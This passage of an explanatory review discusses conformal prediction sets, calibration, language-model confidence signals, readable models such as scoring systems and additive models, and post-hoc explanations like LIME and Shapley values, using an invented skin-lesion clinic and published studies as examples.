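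Next the clinic sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest. To find the threshold's position in that list, it adds one to the number of cases, multiplies by the desired coverage, and rounds up if necessary. Here 100 × 0.9 is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.62, the *prediction set* for a new patient contains every label with a score of 0.62 or less, which is every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.38.

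If a photograph has 90% for a harmless mole, the set then contains only that label. If melanoma has 48% and a harmless mole has 41%, the set contains both. If the three most likely labels have 35%, 33% and 32%, none reaches the 38% cutoff and the set is empty. A doctor could easily mistake an empty set for good news, but it occurs when no label is clearly more likely than the others. Other scores avoid most empty sets by adding up probabilities, starting with the most likely label.

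The guarantee is based on the rank of the new patient's score. If the new patient comes from the same source as the 99 calibration patients, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. When it is, it is at or below the threshold, so the true label is in the set. This holds however the model works and however good it is, although a poor model will produce long sets. Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new patients no longer come from the same source as the calibration patients.

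The 90% is also an average, both over the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn and over patients. With 99 cases, the coverage from any one calibration set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Coverage can also differ between groups of patients. If a tenth of patients have lesions on the palms or soles, which look unlike the rest, coverage could be only 60% for them and 93.3% for everyone else, because 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 93.3% is 90%. The clinic could notice this by counting how often the prediction set included the eventual diagnosis in each group. It could then use a separate threshold for each group, if it had enough calibration cases in each. But no method can guarantee 90% for each individual patient without making assumptions about the data. Hullman and colleagues found that applied papers nonetheless sometimes describe the sets as "personalized" measures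 of uncertainty.

### A randomised experiment with prediction sets

Researchers had assumed that such sets would help people, but had barely tested this. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 450 paid participants and registered their plan in advance. Each participant either named everyday objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classified a name in a Wikipedia sentence as, for example, a politician or a sports team. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers made sure that both kinds of help included the right answer about equally often, and told participants how often that was.

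| Task | Possible answers | Accuracy of model's first choice | Average size of conformal set | Accuracy gain over three-label lists (*d*) | Time compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83% | 1.68 | 0.5 | No significant difference |
| Emotions | 10 | 67% | 2.49 | 0.4 | No significant difference |
| Names | 20 | 91% | 1.82 | 0.7 | Faster (*d* = 0.9) |

The *d* in the table is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread among participants. People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with three-label lists in all three tasks, and the advantage of conformal sets over no help was larger, with *d* from 0.8 to 1.0. Three-label lists significantly improved accuracy over no help in only two tasks. In the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three-label lists.

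The gain was largest when the set contained a single label. In a follow-up, Cresswell and colleagues used a less efficient procedure that produced longer sets for the emotion task (2.77 labels on average), and accuracy fell to 56.9%. They attribute the benefit both to the shorter sets and to the information in their varying length, but the trial can't show how much each contributed. The trial also had no group that saw one answer with a calibrated percentage, which is probably what the clinic would get instead of a set.

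Participants chose an answer from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. This match doesn't show that they chose answers outside the set when it omitted the correct one. Dr Blake also accepted advice at the right rate. In the emotion and name tasks, the model's first choice alone was more accurate than participants were with any form of help. In the object task, participants did better than the model, but its help tended to make them less accurate on objects it recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries.

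Participants in the emotion task read on screen that there was a 92% probability that the answer was one of the listed labels. That was true on average, but not necessarily for the particular list they saw. Cresswell and colleagues warn that longer lists may contain the correct answer less often.

### What a person can do with a set

The trial shows that sets helped, but not how people should use one to make a decision. Hullman and colleagues asked what a perfectly rational person could do with a set. Someone who already knew how every feature of a photograph relates to every diagnosis would learn nothing from the set, because it is calculated from the same photograph. Someone who knew only how often each diagnosis was right when each set appeared could apply Bayes' rule. But that person would have memorised something like the calibration records, and would have no direct use for the 90%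 guarantee.

Suppose that before looking at the software, a doctor thinks a lesion has a 1/2 chance of being a harmless mole, 1/3 of being a keratosis (a common harmless growth) and 1/6 of being a melanoma. The software then gives a set of possible labels, keratosis and melanoma, using a method whose sets contain the right label 90% of the time. The doctor might give 90% to the labels in the set and divide it in the original ratio of two to one, which gives 60% for keratosis, 30% for melanoma and 10% for a mole. This treats the method's overall success rate as the chance that this particular set is right. Hullman and colleagues class it as reasoning from mistaken beliefs about how the sets are produced.

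A very cautious doctor can use the set more easily, by treating each label in it as a real possibility and choosing the action with the least bad worst outcome, which here is a biopsy. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Kiyani and co-authors that this is the best strategy for limiting the worst case. Hullman and colleagues found no single best procedure for someone who wants the best result on average, whereas a calibrated probability comes with one, like the clinic's 5% rule. They don't conclude that clinics should avoid sets, since people may not use probabilities ideally either. In interviews they cite, clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, and a list may suit that task well.

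### Unfamiliar cases

A model can be unsure because a case is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a program that identifies military vehicles. Some photographs resemble the training images but don't show enough detail to distinguish two types of vehicle, and more training data of the same kind would not help. More data could solve the problem when a vehicle has a new camouflage pattern. An explanation of the program's answer about that vehicle could mislead an analyst, because the program has no meaningful way to relate the image to its training images.

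An ordinary confidence figure often fails to flag the new vehicle. Training fits the model to typical cases, so its confidence in cases far from the training data is an extrapolation and may still be close to 100%. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) proposes scoring the case against the training data instead. The method finds the case's nearest neighbours, such as the ten most similar training photographs. If even these are far away, the data don't represent the case. If they are close but have conflicting labels, the case is ambiguous. The method converts both findings into probabilities and combines them into a warning score. In experiments on several kinds of data, models did worse on cases with higher scores. Methods based on the model's own uncertainty missed some of the problems in regions with few training examples. Conformal sets have the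 same weakness there because their guarantee is an average.

If the clinic's classifier calls a dark streak under a fingernail "harmless, 97%", but the closest training photographs are all of skin, the doctor has a specific reason to ignore the 97%. If the closest photographs are similar to the streak but evenly split between melanomas and moles, the sensible response is a biopsy. Because these situations call for different actions, reporting similarity and agreement separately is more useful than combining them into one number.

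Distance scores depend on how the software measures similarity. Two photographs can score as similar because their colour and lighting match, even when the lesions are very different. The scores also can't be used to detect a model's reliance on a shortcut such as surgical ink, because a marked mole would closely resemble the training photographs. And the model may still be right about a case far from its training data, so a clinic that ignored the model on every unusual case would lose some good advice.

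### When the doctor has other information

The clinic's 5% rule works if the model's figure reflects everything the doctor knows. Usually it doesn't, because the doctor can feel the lesion and ask whether it has grown. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proved that perfectly calibrated confidence can then make the best decisions practically impossible to discover. The invented figures below show how. The model gives each lesion a 20% or 50% chance of being melanoma, and the doctor has already formed an opinion.

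| Model's figure for melanoma | Doctor not worried | Doctor worried | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| 50% | 14 of 40 (35%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The right-hand column shows that the model is perfectly calibrated. The doctor's judgment is good too, since 65% of the lesions that worry the doctor are melanomas and only 15% of the others are. But among the lesions that worry the doctor, those with the higher figure are *less* likely to be melanomas. This could easily happen, because if the photograph looks fairly harmless and the doctor is worried anyway, the reason may be a hard lump that the camera can't show. If the photograph looks bad, the doctor may be worried about the same dark patches that raised the model's figure, so the worry adds little information.

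Suppose a clinic considers an immediate disfiguring operation justified only when the risk is above 70%. When the doctor is worried, the best policy is to operate if the model gives a 20% risk and wait if it gives 50%, but no sensible doctor would adopt this policy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person who acts at one level of confidence would also act at a higher one, and they prove that in some situations every such policy is worse than the best one.

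They propose calibrating the model separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence. The software would ask for the doctor's opinion first and then display 5%, 35%, 60% or 80%, so that a higher figure always meant a higher risk. They proved that if the figures meet this condition, at least one sensible policy is optimal, and that if they approximately meet it, one is nearly optimal. This method requires more calibration data, and the confidence figure can differ from doctor to doctor.

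They also reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans who had received advice from a classifier on four tasks. In every task, people raised their confidence when the classifier's was higher, as the theory assumes. People did better with the advice than without it in all four tasks, but they beat the classifier alone only at recognising cities from photographs, where its confidence was best aligned with theirs. In the task of dating paintings, advice raised their AUC from 0.73 to 0.82, but the classifier alone reached 0.87. The tasks differ in many other ways, so Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution and call for an experiment that varies the alignment within one task. A follow-up paper, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), pursues the question.

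### Three signals from language models

The simplest confidence signal comes from the probabilities a language model calculates as it writes. The model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, a tester can compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For a longer answer, multiplying the token probabilities would give longer answers lower scores, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. These scores measure how predictable the wording was. A model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which lowers the score of either answer even though both name the same diagnosis.

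Another signal is how often the model gives the same answer. Software can ask the model the same question ten times, group the answers by meaning and count the largest group. If eight answers agree, the confidence is 80%. This avoids the problem with synonyms but takes ten times as much computation. Answers can also agree because the model tends to favor one response. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which may answer "7" more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Similarly, a factual error that a model makes every time would score 100%.

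The third signal is the confidence expressed in the model's own output, either as a number or in words such as "probably". It is the only one of the three that most chatbot users see without extra effort, but such words are imprecise even between people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, reports that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. The meaning also depends on context. In one experiment the review cites, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, although the two were equally common. Ulmer and colleagues also tested five commercial language models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. The models' use of such words depended heavily on the subject and the conversation.

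Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared the three signals. They collected 115 expressions of uncertainty from psychological studies and used human ratings, an average of 336 for each expression, to turn models' words into numbers. For GPT-4o on science questions, the words separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than token probabilities or agreement. On school arithmetic, the words did worse than chance, and across the wider set of tests they were weaker than the best alternatives. One reason is that models attach less uncertainty than people do to words like "possible".

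Duan and colleagues then fitted a new number to each expression for each model, choosing the numbers that best predicted whether that model's answers were right. With these numbers, the words in a single answer did about as well as methods that need repeated answers. So the words carried useful information that a reader relying on their ordinary meanings would have partly missed.

Software could also change the words to suit the reader. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds and correct that estimate by Platt scaling. They then look up expressions that match the corrected figure in a dictionary, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% on questions like those used to fit the correction. But the dictionary is based on ratings by language models, and Duan and colleagues'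 results are a reason to check it with human readers.

### What readers think a language model knows

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers. They recruited 301 people in the United States and used three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. They picked questions from academic multiple-choice tests and trivia collections to cover the full range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right without seeing the model's token probabilities.

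Those probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates had AUCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. The models tended to be overconfident on these questions too, but much less so than the participants.

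In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied in length. People adjusted their estimates to the wording, as they should. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, but length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is chance. A reader who finds a detailed answer convincing can ask whether the details would look any different if the answer were wrong.

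Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This analysis simulates a system that always matches its wording to its confidence, since no group of participants used one.

The better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to give their own answer, and 82% of the time they gave the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to do better. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps people who can find a better one or postpone the decision, but participants in this experiment could do neither.

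### Words, steps or whole answers

The wording of a warning affects how people respond to it. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and co-authors, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...", and an impersonal version of the same warning worked less well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) builds on that experiment to study where in an answer the uncertainty should appear. One answer can contain both a well-known fact and a guess, and a single percentage for the whole answer doesn't show which is which.

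The 192 participants, none of whom had medical jobs, each saw eight difficult medical questions with answers that a small version of GPT-4o had written in advance. Four answers were right and four were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information, and another quarter saw one uncertainty number for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a number for each, and the fourth saw the uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

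| What participants saw | Agreed with the model | Own answer right |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One figure for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| A figure for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shading the words made people agree with the model significantly more often, even though it was meant as a warning. Perhaps a few red words made the rest of the text look safe. The figures for reasoning steps did not significantly increase agreement, but they reduced outside checking. Participants who saw them clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability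 from it alone. If so, people were using the model's estimates of its own uncertainty in place of independent evidence.

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest this may be because the questions were difficult and the models were overconfident. The comparison between displays also can't isolate the effect of detail, because the shading came from token probabilities, the other figures were self-reported, and each display had its own visual design. In all four groups, people agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones, and no display detectably widened that difference.

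## Models simple enough to read

A confidence figure can warn a doctor that an answer is doubtful, but it gives no reason for the doubt. If a model is simple enough, the doctor can look for the reason in the formula itself. To get such a model, developers have to ask for simplicity as well as accuracy. Rudin and colleagues express this as a search through a family of models for the model *f* that minimises

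average error(*f*) + *C* × penalty(*f*),

subject to constraints that suit the field. The penalty measures how hard the model is to understand, and *C* sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce it. For a decision tree, the penalty could be the number of endpoints. If the error is the share of wrong answers and *C* is 0.01, an extra endpoint is worth having only if it lowers the error rate by more than one percentage point. A constraint might be that the predicted risk never falls as a lesion gets wider. The right penalty depends on the data. Using fewer factors usually makes a model of medical records easier to follow, but a model that used only a few pixels of a photograph would be no easier to understand.

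### Four kinds of readable model

A *scoring system* is a short list of points that a person can add up without a computer. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Patients get 4 points if they are 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 if it is at least 40. Women lose 6 points. Anyone with more than 1 point should have a diagnostic test. A reader can work out that every man of 60 qualifies for the test on age alone, while a woman of 60 qualifies only if she also has high blood pressure or a body mass index of at least 40. A doctor can then judge whether that is sensible.

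A *decision tree* is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. Older programs chose the questions one at a time, picking the best one at each step, and never revised earlier choices. On one standard test problem, such a program built a tree with 16 endpoints that was right on 69% of the test cases. A newer program, which searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, built a tree with nine endpoints that was right on 73%.

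A *generalised additive model* has a separate curve for each factor. Software reads one value off each curve, adds the values to a baseline and converts the total into a probability *p*:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = baseline + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

The curves can bend, so the risk can stay flat until age 50 and then climb. Developers can also add terms for pairs of factors and show each as a coloured grid.

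*Prototype models* can handle photographs. One network compares parts of a bird photograph with prototypes, which are parts of its training photographs. It labels the bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. A person can check these comparisons but can't follow how the network turns pixels into the features it compares. The comparisons can still expose a shortcut. For example, a dermatologist would notice if one of the prototypes in a lesion classifier were a patch of surgical ink.

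### An invented lesion score

Suppose a developer offers the hypothetical clinic a scoring system as an alternative to its photograph classifier. The doctor adds up the points and takes a biopsy if the total is 3 or more.

| Finding in the invented score | Points |
|---|---|
| Wider than 6 mm | +2 |
| Irregular border | +2 |
| More than one colour | +1 |
| Patient is 60 or older | +1 |
| Changed in the past three months | −2 |

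A 40-year-old has a brown lesion that is 8 mm wide, has an irregular border and has recently grown. The total is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, so a doctor following the score would not do a biopsy. A dermatologist would object to the last row, because recent change is a well-known warning sign of melanoma. With +2 in that row, the total would be 6.

The minus sign could have come from how patients ended up in the developer's archive. Perhaps most patients with unchanged lesions were there because another doctor had found the lesion suspicious, while patients who had noticed a change came on their own and usually had something harmless. Recent change would then be associated with harmless lesions throughout the archive, and the minus sign would look correct when tested on cases from the same archive.

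The table also has no row for a previous melanoma, although patients who have had one are more likely to get another. A doctor who notices this can biopsy such patients at a lower total score. A list of inputs would reveal the same gap in an opaque model, but it wouldn't show how much each input raises or lowers the model's prediction.

### Pneumonia and asthma

A real model had a fault much like the minus sign in the invented example. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. But another program in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

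The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

Testing the model on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because they came from the same dataset and the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care and done well. A model that gave these asthmatics a low risk predicted their outcomes correctly, so reversing the effect of asthma would probably have lowered its test score. The hospital needed to know which patients would die if sent home, but the data only recorded deaths after the usual care.

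The researchers assumed that the neural networks contained the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, but not what other dangerous patterns the networks might contain, so they chose logistic regression, a simpler additive method. Logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight, but they could easily change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 of the pneumonia patients. It had 56 terms, one for each of 46 factors and ten for pairs of factors. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the work, reports that the rules from the 1990s had not included the chest-pain pattern. So reading one model is an unreliable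 way to find out what another has learned from the same data.

The curves also exposed faults in the records. The dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because normal rates were recorded as zero. A jump in risk at about age 67 was harder to interpret. It might reflect retirement or a change of insurance, or it might be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, and that a curve can change when developers add or remove other factors. If someone deleted asthma and retrained the model, a related factor such as wheezing might take over part of its effect.

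Large models are harder to inspect this way. The same researchers built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody can read that many curves carefully, so they sorted the terms by how much each one contributed to an individual patient's risk. Sorting helps a doctor understand one prediction, but a faulty curve could go unnoticed until a patient arrives whose prediction it affects.

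### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

On the pneumonia data, the additive model had an AUC of 0.857. The best opaque method in the 2015 comparison had 0.849, and logistic regression had 0.843. Rudin and colleagues argue that such results are common, and that developers should not assume they must give up accuracy to get a readable model. One of their examples is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 inputs, and typing errors in those inputs have affected its results, yet it seems to be no more accurate than a small decision tree with a few factors.

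The main argument for this view is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which four people describe the same killing differently. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO. The researchers tried seven kinds of model, including a neural network, and all were right between 70% and 74% of the time. A readable additive model had the highest average accuracy, and a tree with seven endpoints reached about 72%. But the models relied on different factors. When the researchers scrambled one risk estimate in the records, the error measure rose by 18% for one opaque model and by only 1% for the additive one.

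Some of the good models are likely to be simple, for a geometric reason. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple neighbour whose predictions differ from its own by at most a small distance δ. If the set of good models is large enough to contain a ball of radius δ around some complicated model, it also contains that model's simple neighbour. Each further ball of this kind that fits into the set without overlapping the others adds at least one more simple model.

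The set of models with close to the best accuracy tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, meaning that cases with identical records can turn out differently. Complicated models then tend to fit chance patterns in the training data, which cancels their advantage. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls trying to predict manhole fires in New York from old and messy records. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could understand the simpler model, so their comments helped correct the data.

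Images and text, by contrast, have little noise to limit how accurate complicated models can be. A photograph of a chair, for example, always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that enormous neural networks dominate vision and language. The 2021 survey was more hopeful about images, citing prototype networks that were about as accurate as opaque ones, but people can follow only part of what the prototype networks do. The clinic's photographs fall somewhere in between, because they are images but don't always show what the diagnosis is.

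Recent comparisons on tables of data partly support Rudin. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six methods for predicting a number from small datasets. A readable additive model had an average rank of 2.3, ahead of XGBoost, a popular opaque method, at 3.3. It came behind TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, at 1.6. The researchers also used TabPFN to find the combinations of factors worth including in the additive model.

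Ranks don't show how much accuracy a reader would lose by choosing a readable model. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive one 0.900, so the opaque model would correctly rank about 17 more pairs of cases in every 1,000. The researchers interpret this as inconclusive evidence against Rudin's position. Additive models do worst when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of several factors, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), though they remain competitive on small tables.

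Choosing between readable methods also takes work. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics were a poor guide to which method would suit it. A clinic would have to build several readable models and compare them with an opaque one on its own data to learn how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using a readable model.

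### Do people make better decisions with a readable model?

Rudin and colleagues' formula does not measure whether people understand the result. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes a testable definition, under which a model is interpretable if its user reaches the same results as the model from the same inputs. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had already measured this ability and two others that matter more for reliance. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance.

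Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that added up a few weighted factors. Some saw a model with two factors, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group saw the weights and half saw only the prediction. The model's predictions were the same for everyone on all but one of the test apartments, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation. In the first experiment, participants looked at each apartment, guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

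People who saw the weights of the two-factor model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the opaque model with eight factors. Following it more closely would have helped, since participants' own estimates were less accurate on average than the model's.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high. Participants who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than those who didn't. The researchers changed the procedure in later experiments to find out why.

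| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | First version | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the unusual layout | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

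Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment. A mistaken assumption may also have helped the opaque model's users. They seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price than it did, and this low guess may have pulled their own estimates down. If so, their better estimates are not evidence that they understood the model's weakness.

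These results complicate the idea that people can decide whether to trust a model if they can read it. Participants could see the faulty weight and still did worse when they needed to distrust the model. But the researchers saw from the same weight that the model overvalued bathrooms, and they used this to work out what kind of apartment would expose the fault. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model. The participants were pricing one apartment after another, not searching for faults as the researchers were.

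The experiments are therefore evidence that readability does not help people judge individual predictions, at least when members of the public use this kind of model. They provide less evidence about the decision to adopt a model, because nobody asked the participants to inspect the weights and accept or reject the model as a whole. For the invented clinic, it would be sensible to have a dermatologist study the score before the clinic adopts it. During appointments, the software could hide the points until a doctor asks for them, and flag unusual patients. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest both software features but did not test hiding the points.

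### Is reading a model necessary at all?

Shen argues that people can decide whether to trust a model without reading it, and ranks the kinds of access they can have by level. At level 0, people don't know the model exists. At level 1, they know about it but can run it only in limited ways. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any data, and at level 3 they can also see how it works.

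Shen concludes that level 2 is sufficient for evaluating trust, because success on a trust contract depends only on how the model behaves, and someone at level 2 can run it on any data and any task. Level 3 is therefore not necessary. Shen also argues that understanding a model without running it is not sufficient, because engineers can check a short program by reading it but have to test a long one. Shen allows that reading may be enough when both the model and the contract are simple, so the claim that people need to run a model applies to "many real problems" rather than all of them, although the paper's title does not include this limit.

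The pneumonia case challenges the claim that level 2 is sufficient. Anyone with access to the neural networks could have run them on any imaginable patient, but this would only have produced more predictions. To check those predictions, the researchers needed to know what happened to asthmatic patients when hospitals sent them home, and they could not ethically send patients home to find out. In Shen's terms, they could not estimate the model's success and had to infer it from other evidence.

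A tester could have gathered some of that evidence by running the model. They could have entered the same patient twice, with and without asthma, seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and asked a doctor whether this made sense. Shen recommends what-if tests of this kind, and one would probably have exposed the asthma problem without anyone examining the network's internals.

Reading a model has an advantage over testing it when nobody knows which fault to look for. A doctor who has read all 56 terms of the additive model has seen everything that can affect its predictions. In a neural network, the effect of asthma may depend on the other 45 factors. Even if each factor had only two possible values, there would be about 70 trillion (2⁴⁶) possible patients, and a tester who tried a few million could miss a dangerous combination.

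Shen concedes much of this. Even when people can run a model on any input they choose, it may take enormous effort to justify trusting it, while a person who understands the model can think of revealing cases with little or no data. Reading can also help when people can't fully state the contract. Someone may see that a model is unfair and only later work out which definition of fairness it violates. Shen would prefer that developers write the contract first and then build a model to satisfy it. That is good advice, but before the asthma rule appeared, few people would have thought to require that a model not mistake the benefits of intensive care for low risk.

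Shen also thinks reading a model is especially useful for finding its limitations. If an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, it will probably fail on pictures without spoons. Finding a dozen sensible rules in a model is much weaker evidence that it will succeed. Rudin and colleagues would not dispute the need for testing, since the physician in one of their examples validates a finished scoring system on new data before using it. They also think interpretability is unnecessary for low-stakes decisions and for answers that people can easily check. The remaining disagreement is mostly about high-stakes decisions where a test can't reproduce the conditions of use.

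Shen's strongest objection is that an opaque model is more trustworthy than a readable one if it clearly fulfils a contract better. This is true, but the comparison has to measure what the contract requires. The pneumonia researchers chose logistic regression and accepted an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.86 on one dataset and a loss of about 0.02 on another. Those figures came from patients who had received the usual care, so no one could conclude from them that the neural networks would have been better at deciding whom to send home.

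## Explanations computed for opaque models

The photograph classifier at the invented clinic is a neural network, and nobody can read it the way a doctor reads a scoring table. With each answer, its developer supplies a coloured map that shows in red the parts of the photograph that mattered most to the prediction. The map is a *post-hoc explanation*, because a separate program produces it after the model has made its prediction. Such programs appeal to buyers, who can keep an opaque model and still get a reason for each answer. But the program's explanation of the model can be wrong, as can the model's prediction about the lesion.

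### LIME

LIME relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016. To explain a photograph, the program first divides it into patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies, greys out random patches in each one, and records the model's answer to every copy. Finally, it fits a simple formula that adds up a fixed weight for each visible patch. Copies that closely resemble the original count for more in the fitting. For a text, the program deletes words instead of patches. The formula *g* is the one that minimises

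Σ π(*z*) × ( *f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*) )² + complexity(*g*),

where *f* is the opaque model, *z* is an altered copy and π(*z*) is its closeness to the original. The complexity term keeps the formula short, for example by allowing at most ten patches.

Suppose the clinic's classifier gives a photograph an 80% chance of showing a melanoma. Hiding a ruler at the edge of the picture lowers that figure by about 50 points, whichever other patches are visible, while hiding the dark centre of the lesion lowers it by about 5. LIME would give the ruler a weight of about 50 and the centre about 5. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so the classifier could be using the ruler as a shortcut, like surgical ink, and the doctor would have good reason to ignore the classifier's answer.

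LIME can only give explanations in terms of the pieces it hides. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch can explain that label, because the tint covers the whole photograph. Also, if a model behaves in a complicated way even close to the case, no simple sum will fit it well, but LIME can measure and report how bad the fit is. To check LIME's accuracy, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to models simple enough for them to know which features each prediction used. LIME found more than 90% of those features.

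### Shapley values

SHAP, another widely used program, divides the credit for a prediction among the model's inputs. It uses *Shapley values*, a method from game theory that *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) describes as a fair distribution of credit. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, across every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

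A hypothetical opaque model predicts melanoma from a lesion's width and border. Its invented predictions for one patient with a wide, irregular lesion are as follows.

| Facts available to the model | Predicted risk of melanoma |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Width only | 20% |
| Border only | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

If width comes first, it raises the risk by 10 points, from 10% to 20%. If it comes second, it raises the risk by 30 points, from 30% to 60%. Width gets the average, which is 20 points. The border adds 20 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so it gets 30. Together they account for the whole 50-point difference between 10% and 60%.

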